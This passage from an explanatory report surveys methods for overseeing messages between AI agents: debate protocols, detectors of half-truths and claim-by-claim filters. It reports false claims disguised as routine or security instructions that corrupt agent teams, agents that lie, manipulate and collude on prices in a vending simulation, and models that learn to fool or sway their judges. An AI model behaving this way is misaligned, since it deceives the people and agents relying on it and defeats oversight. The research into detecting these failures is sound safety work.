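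These figures are probably higher than an overseer should expect, because the test leaves out previews on which the two labelling models disagreed. The test also has an even mix of misleading and non-misleading previews, and false alarms would make up a larger share of flags if misleading messages were rarer. Among 1,000 messages of which 50 are misleading, a detector with the rates of Qwen3-VL-235B would catch 38 and wrongly flag another 38. One with OMGuard's rates would catch 44 but wrongly flag 152.

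Missing background or conditions caused 67% of the misleading previews, so a small addition often fixed them. OMGuard could add at most three words to a headline, and it detected and corrected 75% of the misleading ones. When a rewriting model received only the label "misleading", the success rate was 17%. An overseer that sends a half-truth back to its sender should therefore say which fact is missing.

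### Splitting what the sender knew

An overseer that can see the sender's records can turn the usual procedure around, and split those records instead of the message. Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, take this approach to answers from language models. Their system splits the information that a model received into single facts and gives each one a weight from 1 to 3 (decisive for the conclusion). It then scores how the answer treats each fact, from 0 (no manipulation) to 1 (high), on four measures:

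- **Quantity:** whether the answer omits or buries the fact.
- **Quality:** whether it distorts the fact.
- **Relation:** whether it changes the subject to avoid the fact.
- **Manner:** whether it obscures the fact with vague wording or jargon.

The names match Grice's maxims. They come from Information Manipulation Theory, an account of how people deceive each other by handling true information selectively. The overall deception score is

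$$M = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, m_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of fact $i$, and $m_i$ is the average of its four scores.

With invented weights, the supplier message would come out like this:

| Fact in the sender's records | Weight | In the message? | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B delivered late. | 2 | Yes | 0 |
| The company lost two customers. | 2 | Yes | 0 |
| The customers left before the late delivery. | 3 | No | 0.25 |
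| A quotes 4% less per unit. | 3 | Yes | 0 |
| A's quote leaves out shipping. | 3 | No | 0.25 |

An omitted fact scores 1 on quantity and, in this example, 0 on the other three measures, so its average is 0.25. The whole message scores 0.12 out of 1, although it hides both of the facts that would change the decision. Averaging gives a lower score to a sender that only omits facts than to one that also changes the subject. Cai and colleagues also test using the highest of the four scores rather than the average, which would raise the message's score to 0.46.

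Two experts labelled 600 answers that DeepSeek-R1 had written in situations that put pressure on it to deceive, such as promoting a college that had no elite partnerships. Cai and colleagues report that their method detected the deceptive answers better than five other text-only methods. The situations supplied all the relevant facts, but in a company, a sender may have read thousands of records, and someone has to decide which ones the message should have mentioned.

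*Beyond Precision* (2026) measures omission more simply. It collects the facts that a full answer should contain and computes recall, the share of those facts that the answer covers. It also computes the share of the answer's claims that are supported. The supplier message would get 100% for support and 60% for recall, since it includes three of the five facts in the table. Weighting the facts by importance would lower its recall further.

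### Premises that nobody states

Almost every argument depends on unstated assumptions. "Supplier A is cheaper than B, so we should switch" depends on several, including that A can supply enough parts, that they are as good as B's, and that leaving B costs nothing. A checker given only the stated sentences has no reason to test these assumptions.

Most research on recovering unstated premises studies an easier task. In *Multi-Agent LLM Debate Unveils the Premise Left Unsaid*, Ku, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave models an argument and two candidate premises and asked which one fitted. Two models that discussed the choice were more accurate than single models, because they revised their answers in response to each other's objections. Making each model defend an assigned answer lowered accuracy.

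An overseer has to think of the missing premises itself instead of choosing between two candidates, and several may fit the same argument equally well. If it picks the most plausible one, it may make the sender's bad argument look better than it is. It would be safer to list several premises and check the ones the decision depends on.

### Checking the conclusion a receiver would draw

Current models are much better at predicting what a reader will conclude than at explaining how a message misleads. Yi gave five models all 2,216 messages, each with a short description of its context but without the fact-check or the evidence behind it. Depending on the model, 84% to 97% of the predicted conclusions fully matched the reference, and Claude Fable 5 did best.

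When the models had to name how a message misled, the best F1 was only 0.52, averaged over the six ways and "not misleading". It was 0.46 for omission and 0.39 for messages that weren't misleading. A model can't identify what a message omits without the evidence.

These results have two weaknesses. Only 63 of the messages were not misleading, which is too few to show how often a model would wrongly label an honest message as misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the five models, also drafted the reference labels before people checked them, which may have raised its scores.

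Together with the preview experiment, they suggest that an overseer could add another check to the claim-by-claim one. One model sees only the message and writes down what the receiver would conclude. A second model sees the records and writes down what they support. The overseer then compares the two conclusions to find facts the message left out. For the supplier message, the first model might write "switching to A will save money and keep customers", and the second "A costs more with shipping, and the customers left before the late delivery".

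The first model could be the same one the receiver runs on. It would then share the receiver's blind spots, which should help it predict how the receiver will misread a message, though they also make it a poor judge of whether the message is sound.

The overseer can limit false alarms by checking whether the difference would change what the receiver does. If A were still cheaper with shipping included, leaving out the shipping cost would be a minor fault.

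### Pooling claims across messages

A false impression may also form across several messages, none of which is misleading by itself. Suppose a warehouse agent reports that Supplier B delivered late, and a sales agent later reports that the company lost two customers. The purchasing agent receives both reports and wrongly infers that the late delivery caused the loss. Each report is complete for its own purpose, and the senders may not have intended the inference.

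*ASSERT* addresses this problem in conversations with a single AI system. It counts false impressions that build up over several turns, and warns that counting only plainly false statements would miss them. In a group of agents, the overseer has to pool the claims each receiver has seen from all senders and use them to predict what that receiver will conclude.

Pooling messages can also avoid wrongly flagging an honest sender. If the purchasing agent told the receiver yesterday that A's quotes never include shipping, today's message can leave that out without misleading the receiver, though it would look like a half-truth if checked alone.

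Pooling claims gives the overseer many more pairs to compare. The overseer can reduce the number by pooling only claims about the same decision, such as which supplier to use, but may then miss a relevant fact that an agent sent while working on something else.

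## What if no one can say which step of an argument is wrong?

A long argument can reach a false conclusion without anyone being able to find the faulty step. Unlike a half-truth, such an argument contains at least one claim that is false or too strongly worded, so checking each claim could in principle catch the fault. But the overseer may not have time to check every step, or the fault in each step may be too small to flag.

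### One bad step or many small overstatements

Suppose a planning agent justifies a decision with 100 steps of reasoning, the conclusion needs all of them, and one is wrong. An overseer who has time to check five steps, picked at random, has a 5% chance of finding the error, and would have to check 95 steps for a 95% chance. If 20 steps were wrong, five random checks would find at least one 68% of the time. Random checks are therefore much better at catching an argument with many errors than one with a single error.

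Running an automatic checker on all 100 steps doesn't solve the problem. At the error rates of the two GauntletScore models described earlier, it would flag about 11 correct steps and miss the wrong one a third of the time.

The fault can also be spread over the whole message. Suppose a message states 20 independent claims as facts, but each is only 95% likely to be true. The chance that all of them are true is

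$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

An overseer that accepts any claim at least 90% likely to be true would accept all 20 claims, although at least one is probably false. If each claim is exactly 90% likely to be true, seven are enough to bring the chance that all are true below half. This can happen even when the sender is honest, and a splitter that drops every "probably" can produce the same result from a careful message.

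### Obfuscated arguments

Arguments with a flawed step that is hard to find are a known problem in research on debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their human supervisors. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. They split an argument into smaller claims, pick one, split it again, and continue until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to evaluate. The judge never reads the whole argument and relies on the honest debater to choose the claims that lead to the flaw.

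*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports tests of this idea on physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had gotten at least one easier physics problem wrong, so they probably couldn't work out the answers themselves.

Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they call an obfuscated argument. As far as they could tell, a debater could build one for every physics question they studied. They gave worked examples but no success rates, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

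Honest arguments could look much the same. Some had around 30 claims, with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

### Why an honest opponent can't point to the flaw

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the difficulty with RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. A quick test shows the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater could argue that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The opponent knows at least one of these claims is false, but a reliable way to tell which would let them factor the number, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

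The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. Suppose the false conclusion is "Supplier A will cost less than Supplier B this year". The debater picks another claim that is about 50% likely, such as "fuel prices will fall", and asserts two things:

- Fuel prices will fall.
- If fuel prices fall, A will cost less than B.

Together these imply the conclusion. Since the conclusion is false, exactly one of them is false. The conditional claim is false if fuel prices fall, and the forecast is false if they don't. The debater can defend each claim in the same way, using a new 50-50 claim each time. This gives four claims with exactly one false, then eight, and 128 after seven rounds. Each claim then has less than a 1% chance of being the false one.

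An honest opponent can say only that every step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. The honest one may have good reasons for suspicion, such as long experience with similar problems, but be unable to explain them to the judge.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust two kinds of argument: those short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, and those robust enough that only many flaws would make them wrong.

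### Estimating instead of accusing

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One side, the prover, answers a question and defends the answer. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities. After the estimator has said how likely the answer is to be right, each round works like this:

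1. The prover splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim. In the last round, a human judge decides whether it is true.

Each round, the scoring compares the estimator's earlier probability for the current claim with the probability implied by its new estimates. The prover gains if the earlier probability was off in the direction the prover named, and loses if it was off in the other direction. The last round compares the estimate with the judge's answer.

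Take the argument with 100 steps and one flaw that neither side can locate. The estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being true. If the prover picks a step and says "too low", it gains 0.01 when the step turns out to be true and loses 0.99 when it turns out to be false. Its average gain is

$$0.99 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0$$

Saying "too high" also averages zero. The prover can profit only if it knows something about the steps that the estimates don't reflect.

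The estimates must also be consistent with each other. If the estimator treated the 100 steps as independent, its probabilities would imply a 37% chance that all of them are true. That would contradict its estimate that the conclusion is false, and the prover could exploit this. The estimator's probabilities therefore have to reflect that exactly one step is wrong.

For this reason, the protocol requires a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. The number of combinations doubles with each added subclaim and passes a million at 20, so the method is practical only when a claim is split into a few subclaims at a time.

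### What the proof covers and what it excludes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can get an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever the estimator does, where $d$ is the number of rounds and $\rho$ measures how delicate the argument is. The guarantee requires that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that its argument is stable in the sense explained below.

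They also prove that for every prover, some estimator can hold its average reward to at most

$$\frac{\text{share of questions answered correctly}}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computing power. The estimator needs not much more computing power than the prover, provided each claim splits into only a few subclaims. A prover that often gives false answers therefore earns less than an honest one with a stable argument.

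An argument is stable with value $\rho$ if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most $\rho\epsilon$ of being overturned. Suppose an argument concludes that most studies of a drug find that it works, because two-thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so $\rho = 4$.

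If the conclusion needs every one of $n$ subclaims, however, $\rho = n$. In a 100-step argument, a 1% doubt about each step can then overturn the conclusion completely, because it may be certain that one step is wrong even though no one can say which. Requiring a small $\rho$ therefore excludes long arguments in which every step must hold, such as most mathematical proofs. The protocol can't distinguish true arguments of this kind from obfuscated ones, so it rejects both.

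In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) plain-language account, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes objected that the original problem was to distinguish long honest arguments from long dishonest ones, and that anyone can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes thought the result should not much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscation is, and Irving agreed. It is not yet known how often people can find stable arguments for the questions they care about.

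The proof also applies only on average over many questions. It shows that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to find one, because the construction uses the true answers, which would not be available in training. The original theorem defined stability incorrectly, and a July 2026 version corrects the error. Barnes was commenting on the original, but the corrected definition still penalises long chains.

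### How many steps does someone have to check?

A newer protocol removes some of these limits. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), one side splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The other side computes how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed threshold, the first side loses immediately. Otherwise, the second side picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

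The challenger doesn't need to know where the flaw is or estimate anything. If the first side falsely says that two-thirds of studies support a claim, checking one of the supposedly favourable studies exposes the lie at least a quarter of the time, and ten independent checks expose it at least 94% of the time. But if the first side says that 50 of 99 studies support the claim, a single error would reverse the majority, so the challenger might have to check all 50. The agreed limit rules out such an argument. These guarantees hold for every question, not just on average.

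Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if the only way to learn whether a step is true is to ask the judge about it. Their bound implies that if a conclusion depends on 100 separate steps all being true, an overseer would need at least 80 checks to be right 90% of the time.

An overseer of agents may know that one agent's figures are often wrong, and check those first. It may also be able to test the conclusion directly, much as the quick test shows that RSA-2048 isn't prime. If the planning agent concludes after 100 steps that a program will run in under a second, someone can run the program. If it takes longer, the overseer can reject the argument without finding the bad step, though it couldn't tell the sender what to fix.

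### Tests with language models

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained language models to play prover and estimator on questions about passages of several thousand words, with stronger models standing in for the human judge. With a 1-billion-parameter model in each role, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better.

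Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn, and argue that size alone doesn't explain it. Their experiment can't really establish this, because all the models were very small by current standards, the debates were shallow, and the 8-billion-parameter model completed only 120 rounds of training. The experiment does show that the protocol is hard to train, but it included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so it doesn't show whether a well-trained estimator would resist obfuscation.

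Ordinary debate has worked better in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, August 2026) describes experiments at Google DeepMind in which one model solved maths problems and another judged the solutions. When no critic opposed the solver, it learned to fool the judge, and its scores kept rising even after its accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers.

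But the critic also learned to sway the judge with bold type, capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws. In early experiments that didn't limit the length of its visible criticism, accuracy collapsed. A critic could similarly lead an overseer that relies on it to block sound messages. An estimator that returns only numbers has much less room to sway the overseer.

None of these experiments measured how often obfuscated arguments succeed. Irving said in 2025 that the studies since Barnes and Christiano's had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem.

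### Tracking joint probabilities across a message

An overseer can apply part of this to ordinary messages by estimating how likely the claims are to be true together. The rule for two or more claims is

$$P(C_1, \dots, C_n) = P(C_1) \times P(C_2 \mid C_1) \times \dots \times P(C_n \mid C_1, \dots, C_{n-1})$$

where $P(C_2 \mid C_1)$ is the probability of the second claim if the first is true. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives the right answer only when the claims are independent. The table shows three sets of 20 claims, each claim 95% likely to be true:

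| How the claims are related | Separate probabilities multiplied | Actual chance that all are true |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 36% | 36% |
| Figures from one spreadsheet, all right or all wrong | 36% | 95% |
| Exactly one is wrong, but nobody knows which | 36% | 0% |

The separate scores are identical in all three cases, so an overseer that has only those scores can't tell a nearly certain message from one that must contain an error. Barnes and Christiano ran into the same problem in their debates. An honest debater might give two claims a 50% chance each while knowing that they couldn't both be true. Multiplying those numbers gives a 25% chance that both are true, when the correct figure is zero. They solved this by having the debater score the second claim on the assumption that the first is true. The first claim still gets 50%, but the second gets 0%, so the product is zero.

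Dependence also matters when several agents back the same conclusion. If five agents check something independently and each is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 99% of the time. If all five read the same log entry, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one report. Graded strengths in an argument graph can be wrong for the same reason, because the formula for combining supporters doesn't account for shared sources.

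*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents ARES, a method for tracking uncertainty through a chain of reasoning. ARES goes through the chain many times, each time randomly keeping or dropping each starting claim according to its probability. For each later claim, a language model estimates how likely it is to follow from the claims kept so far, and ARES keeps it with that probability. The claim's final score is the average of these estimates over all the runs.

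Suppose a message says that A's quote includes shipping, which is 80% likely, and that A is therefore cheaper. If the model gives "A is cheaper" a 95% chance of following when the shipping claim is kept and 10% when it is dropped, the score is

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.78$$

A checker that read the whole message at once might accept the shipping claim and report something closer to 95%.

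On very long artificial chains, ARES found faulty steps with an F1 of 90.3 out of 100, which was 27.6 points better than the next-best method. Its advantage was much less consistent on other tests. On PRMBench, a test of errors in reasoning steps, ARES scored 64.0 with GPT-4o-mini, while the same model judging all the steps together scored 64.3. ARES also needs a lot of computation. By its own formula, scoring 20 steps to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 335 runs, or 6,700 judgements if none are reused.

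ARES treats the starting claims as independent, so it would get the spreadsheet example wrong. An overseer could correct this by adding "the spreadsheet is right" as a claim on which all 20 figures depend. The overseer would need to know where each claim came from, which is another reason to keep sources in the record.

Small differences between estimates also change the total a lot. For 20 independent claims, it is 36% if each is 95% likely, 54% at 97% and 82% at 99%. Current checkers are far too inaccurate to make such distinctions reliably, so the total is better used as a warning than to decide whether the argument is sound. When it is low, the overseer can ask the sender for a shorter argument or for independent evidence of the conclusion, without having to say which step is wrong.

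## What happens when agents' messages are checked claim by claim?

In two experiments from 2026, researchers checked messages between agents claim by claim. In *From Spark to Fire*, the researchers planted a false claim in a team of agents and put a filter between the agents to stop it from spreading. In the other experiment, the researchers planted nothing and searched thousands of emails between agents running competing businesses for ones that misled the receiver.

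### How far one false claim spreads

*From Spark to Fire* first measured how far an error spreads without a filter, using six popular software frameworks for building teams of agents. In some, the agents form a chain and each passes its results to the next. In others, a supervisor hands out work and collects the results (a star), or all the agents read one shared conversation (a mesh). The researchers put an outdated notice about a data source into one agent's instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent repeated or relied on the notice, and in the sixth, 89% did. Some teams included a reviewer, but the reviewer did not reliably stop the error.

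Where the error began also mattered. In LangGraph, a star framework, an error that started with the supervisor infected the whole team, while one that started with a worker had an infection rate of 10%.

The researchers then inserted one false claim into an ordinary message and checked whether it corrupted the team's final result. The tasks were data analysis, maths problems and science questions that the agents had to look up. A plainly stated false claim usually failed, although it corrupted 47% of one framework's maths results. When the same kind of claim was worded as a routine instruction or a security precaution, it corrupted 77% to 100% of results in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI.

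### The filter, step by step

The filter sits on the message path and holds each message until it has finished these steps:

1. **Split.** GPT-4o-mini splits the message into atomic claims, using FActScore's method.
2. **Compare.** A small entailment model compares each claim with those the filter has already confirmed. The claim is green if the confirmed claims entail it, red if they contradict it, and yellow if they do neither.
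3. **Verify.** The filter looks up some of the yellow claims in a knowledge base that the researchers built, and GPT-4o-mini judges the evidence. A claim can turn green or red, or stay yellow.
4. **Release or return.** If no claim is red, the filter assembles a new message from the green and yellow claims, with the unconfirmed ones tagged as uncertain. If any claim is red, it returns the message to the sender with the rejected claims, the evidence against them and a request to rewrite.

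The sender gets a limited number of attempts. After that, the filter drops the claims that are still red and sends the rest, so the team doesn't get stuck.

In the refund example from the first section, a filter that had already confirmed Alice's approval and the failed test run would mark the claim about her approval green, the claim about the tests red, and the claim about fetching the order yellow. The message would go back to the sender with the test result attached.

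The filter has three modes, which differ only in how many yellow claims they verify. The fast mode (called Speed) verifies none. The balanced mode verifies those from agents in influential positions, such as supervisors and summarisers, and the strict mode verifies all of them.

The researchers call the filter's record of claims a lineage graph. An auditor can use it to trace an error back to the agent that introduced it. The researchers say the same steps can run on old logs, including those of teams that never used the filter. The filter never computes whether a message's conclusion follows from its reasons, so the lineage graph isn't an argument graph of the kind described earlier.

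### How many runs stayed clean

The researchers tested the filter on one framework of each type: MetaGPT (chain), AutoGen (mesh) and LangGraph (star). They compared it with three alternatives. In self-reflection, the sender reviews its own message before sending it. AGrail checks each message as a whole and replaces unsafe ones with a placeholder. The control-flow guard checks which agent hands work to which, but doesn't check the content of the messages.

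The table averages over the three frameworks and the three ways of wording the false claim. A result is clean if the planted claim did not corrupt it, and usable if the team also finished the task. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers usually charge for them.

| Method | Clean | Clean and usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
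| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Filter, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Filter, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Filter, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

Self-reflection kept 32% of runs clean overall, but the rate was about 85% when the false claim was plain and only about 6% when it was disguised. With disguised claims, the filter's three modes kept 86%, 90% and 93% of runs clean.

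AGrail and the control-flow guard kept most results clean, but mainly by stopping the work. The third column matters because an overseer that blocked every message would score 0% there, despite scoring 100% in the "clean" column. The filter scores almost the same in both columns, so returning a message for correction rarely stopped a team from finishing.

The filter's timing probably helped too. It acts before the receiver reads the message, whereas the verifier for the debating agents acted too late to help them.

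### What splitting adds

The researchers also ran the strict mode with one part removed at a time:

| Version | Clean | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2% | 7,365 | 41 |
| Filter without splitting | 40% | 11,663 | 78 |
| Filter without comparing or verifying | 14% | 14,708 | 52 |
| Filter without blocking or returning | 3% | 34,991 | 86 |

Checking whole messages raised the share of clean runs from 2% to 40%, and splitting the messages into claims accounts for most of the further rise to above 90%. Plain claims usually failed even without a filter, so the 2% in the first row suggests that this test used mainly disguised claims.

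The paper gives the 40% as "40.0 ± 49.0" and calls it highly variable. But each run is either clean or not, and the standard deviation of any such yes-or-no result at 40% is

$$\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6} \approx 0.49$$

The 49 points therefore don't measure how much the average might change if someone repeated the test. That depends on the number of runs, which the paper doesn't give for this comparison.

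Splitting helped here, despite the earlier finding that it often makes a checker less accurate. The filter had a different job in this case, which was to find one false claim in a message that was otherwise mostly about the task. A small entailment model that compares the whole message with the confirmed facts may well classify the message as neither supported nor contradicted by them, because most of it concerns other things.

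The last row suggests that flagging claims without blocking them is not enough. When the filter did not block or return anything, it kept only 3% of runs clean, even though it still split and checked every message and token use was almost five times as high as with no filter.

This makes the fast mode's 89% a little puzzling. The fast mode verifies nothing, so it can return a message only if a claim contradicts something the filter has already confirmed. Perhaps the planted claims usually contradicted the task's own facts. Reassembling the message from bare claims may also have removed the wording that made the false claim persuasive. The researchers didn't test these explanations separately. If the first explanation is right, the fast mode could do much worse in a company whose records contain nothing on the subject.

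### Weaker results with a supervisor

The averages also hide weaker results for LangGraph. The table shows the share of its runs that stayed clean:

| Mode | Plain claim | Worded as a routine instruction | Worded as a security precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 94% | 58% | 77% |
| Balanced | 96% | 86% | 77% |
| Strict | 93% | 85% | 77% |

In the other two frameworks, the strict mode never fell below 95%. In LangGraph, almost a quarter of the runs with a supposed security precaution were corrupted in every mode, so verifying more claims made no difference. The paper doesn't explain why. LangGraph's supervisor reads every worker's result and decides what happens next, so a false claim that gets past the filter once can affect all the later work.

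The entailment model is another weak point. The researchers tested it on statements from the teams' real logs, plus some paraphrases and contradictions that they wrote themselves:

| Model | Accuracy | Unsupported statements wrongly marked green | Green marks that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, small (used in the filter) | 71% | 2% | 80% |
| DeBERTa, large | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 21% | 44% |

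Wrongly marking a claim green is the worst error a filter can make, because the error adds the claim to the confirmed facts, where it can support later claims. The small model rarely made this error, while GPT-4o-mini made it often despite its higher overall accuracy.

The paper doesn't give the size of the test, but the percentages fit 52 statements, of which eight were entailed. If so, the small model wrongly marked one unsupported statement green and recognised only four of the eight entailed ones. True claims that it fails to recognise turn yellow, and the strict mode then has to do extra work to verify them. A test this small can't show whether the real rate of wrong green marks is closer to 1% or 10%.

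### Whether the "unconfirmed" tag survives

A claim that the filter releases as unconfirmed is safe only if later agents keep treating it as unconfirmed. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) took claims that the evidence in Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted and passed them through five agents in a row. Each agent summarised what it had received for the next.

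When the five agents passed on plain text, the fifth version kept the original meaning in 63% of cases if they all used the same model, but in only 31% if each used a different one. In the mixed team, 21% of fifth versions contradicted the original claim. When each claim came with a record of its status, source, evidence and history, agents using the same model kept the original meaning in 97% of cases.

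The record itself was slightly less durable, and at each step between 6% and 16% of the outputs failed to reproduce it correctly. The models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some of the improvement may come from the format, because copying a claim from one form to another is easier than summarising it. The experiment had no hostile agent, and nobody checked whether the claims were true.

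### What the filter costs

Without a filter, a run used about 7,400 tokens and took 41 seconds. The fast, balanced and strict modes used roughly three, four and eight times as many tokens for each usable result, and took about four to five times as long. These ratios are approximate because the figures come from different sets of runs.

Splitting messages into claims and verifying them probably uses about half of the strict mode's tokens, judging by the version that checked messages but never returned them for rewriting. Much of the rest presumably goes to rewriting the returned messages and checking them again. The strict mode produced usable results 93% of the time, compared with 88% for the fast mode, but used about 36,000 more tokens per result. The extra tokens may be worthwhile before a large payment, but hardly for routine status reports.

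The cost of the balanced mode depends on how the team is organised. In AutoGen, where all the agents share one conversation, it cost the same as the fast mode. In LangGraph, it cost about as much as the strict mode, probably because so many of the messages involve the supervisor.

Checking can take fewer tokens and less time than this. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) added claim verification to a group of six agents that answered factual questions together. The average number of tokens rose from 3,072 to 3,640, and the time from 7.6 to 9.4 seconds. Some of the paper's tables disagree with each other, so its figures are only a rough guide. When an attacker biased the verifier towards accepting false claims, accuracy fell to 75%, lower than when the attacker controlled one or two of the agents.

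### A test that suits the method

Each run of *From Spark to Fire* contained one planted false claim that could be stated in a sentence. Claim-by-claim checking is best suited to this case. The supplier message would be much harder to catch, because the filter doesn't check for missing facts such as the shipping cost.

The attackers were also easier to stop than a determined attacker would be, because they inserted a single message and never adapted. The researchers say that adversaries who react to events during a run were outside the study's scope. An adaptive sender might learn a lot from this filter, because it returns the evidence behind each rejection. That evidence helps an honest agent correct a mistake, but it also shows a hostile agent what information the filter has.

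Every run in the comparison contained an attack, so the study doesn't show how often the filter would hinder a team of honest agents. The high completion rates are only indirect evidence that this would be rare.

### Emails between competing agents

The second experiment covers agents' messages with no planted errors. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs. Agents, usually four, each run a vending machine business at the same location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, buys stock from suppliers, sets its own prices and tries to make the most profit. The agents can email each other and transfer money or products. They were instructed to run the business profitably, with no instructions for or against deception or price-fixing.

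The researchers examined all 2,583 emails that agents running on 13 different models had sent each other in 20 simulations. They checked the emails after the simulations had ended and blocked none of them, so the study measures how well manipulation can be detected but not whether detecting it would protect the agents.

They called an email misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat, or collusion on the prices customers pay, whether open or hinted at. Agreeing to buy stock together didn't count. They checked each email in three stages, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 wherever a stage needed a language model:

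- **Reading the email.** The model classifies the whole email according to a written codebook. It doesn't know which models sent and received it.
- **Checking the claims.** The model extracts claims of five kinds: the sender's identity, its current prices, its cash balance, its stock, and what it has done in the past. Ordinary code then compares each claim with the simulator's records. A false claim makes the email misaligned, however the first stage classified it.
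- **Reading the reasoning.** The model reads a summary of what the sender was thinking just before it sent the email, and judges whether the sender meant to mislead. It doesn't see the email itself.

The researchers left most claims about cash balances out of the verdict because an agent's cash changes during the day, so the records would have made many honest statements look false.

### What the claim check found

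Misaligned emails made up 12.6% of the total. Every simulation contained some, and 59 of the 79 businesses sent at least one. False factual claims were the main problem in about 65% of the misaligned emails, and collusion in about 21%. The rest mainly involved manipulation or threats.

Checking the claims against the records was essential for finding the false ones. The researchers examined nine emails that this stage had reclassified, and a reader could not have recognised the falsehood in any of them from the text alone.

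In an audit of 46 claims extracted from messages in the vending simulator, the extraction and check were right for 40, compared with 199 out of 200 in the *QUACK* game, where the log recorded every movement. The simulator had no direct record of product transfers, so the code had to infer them from changes in stock. Li and colleagues think the code missed some false claims as a result.

The stage that read whole emails may have missed more. On 50 emails that one of the researchers labelled by hand, it agreed with 92% of the labels. But few of those emails were misaligned, and it caught only 57% of the misaligned ones, which is consistent with four out of seven. The true rate of misaligned emails could therefore be well above 12.6%.

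### Most disagreements start with a missed claim

Li and colleagues repeated all three stages with Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra in place of Claude. The overall results were similar, with Gemini flagging 11.5% of emails as misaligned and GPT flagging 10.4%. The models agreed less about which emails were misaligned. Of the 428 emails flagged by at least one model, 192 were flagged by all three.

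Of 472 disagreements between models about flagged emails, 339 (72%) arose because one model had not extracted the claim that the other had found false. In only 2 cases, the models had extracted comparable claims but the code that checks claims against the records gave them different verdicts.

Extraction is therefore the least reliable step, even with recent models and only five kinds of claim to look for. An overseer could have several models extract claims and check everything that any of them finds. Since code does the checking, the extra claims would take little compute to check. Missing a claim can only let a false statement through, so pooling the models' claims should catch more false statements, though it would also pass on any claims that a model had misread.

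Most of the other disagreements concerned manipulation, the hardest category to agree on. It includes false urgency, taking advantage of a competitor's empty machine, and misleading descriptions that aren't demonstrably false. Neither the records nor an established legal category defines where manipulation begins.

### Why a false claim doesn't show intent

The evidence doesn't support reading the 65% as a count of lies. The researchers had a summary of the sender's reasoning for 131 of the emails with false claims. Claude found a clear intention to mislead in none of them, and the other two models found it in 4 of 127 and 5 of 105. Intent was much easier to confirm in the other categories, especially collusion, where the agents often wrote down their plans to coordinate prices.

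This doesn't prove that the false claims were honest mistakes. A summary can leave out part of the reasoning, and what a model writes before it acts may not reflect why it acts.

The false claims could have been lies or memory failures, since either would produce the same false email. About 85% of them concerned past actions, with 137 about payments and 70 about product transfers. An agent could have checked any of the payments in its bank records, and in 73% of cases it had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. No tool listed past transfers, but the agent had taken part in them and could have kept notes.

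Checking claims before sending an email didn't seem to help much. When an email contained something agents could check, they checked at least one claim immediately before sending it only about a fifth of the time. Of the claims that followed a relevant check, 44% were false, compared with 29% of the others. After adjusting for the type of claim and the model, the researchers could not rule out that this gap was due to chance. They suggest that agents may look things up mostly when the situation is already confusing.

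For payments, an overseer could require the sender to attach the bank record, as Ghosh's Proof-Carrying Messages do for test results and approvals. That would stop the false claim without anyone having to decide whether the sender was lying.

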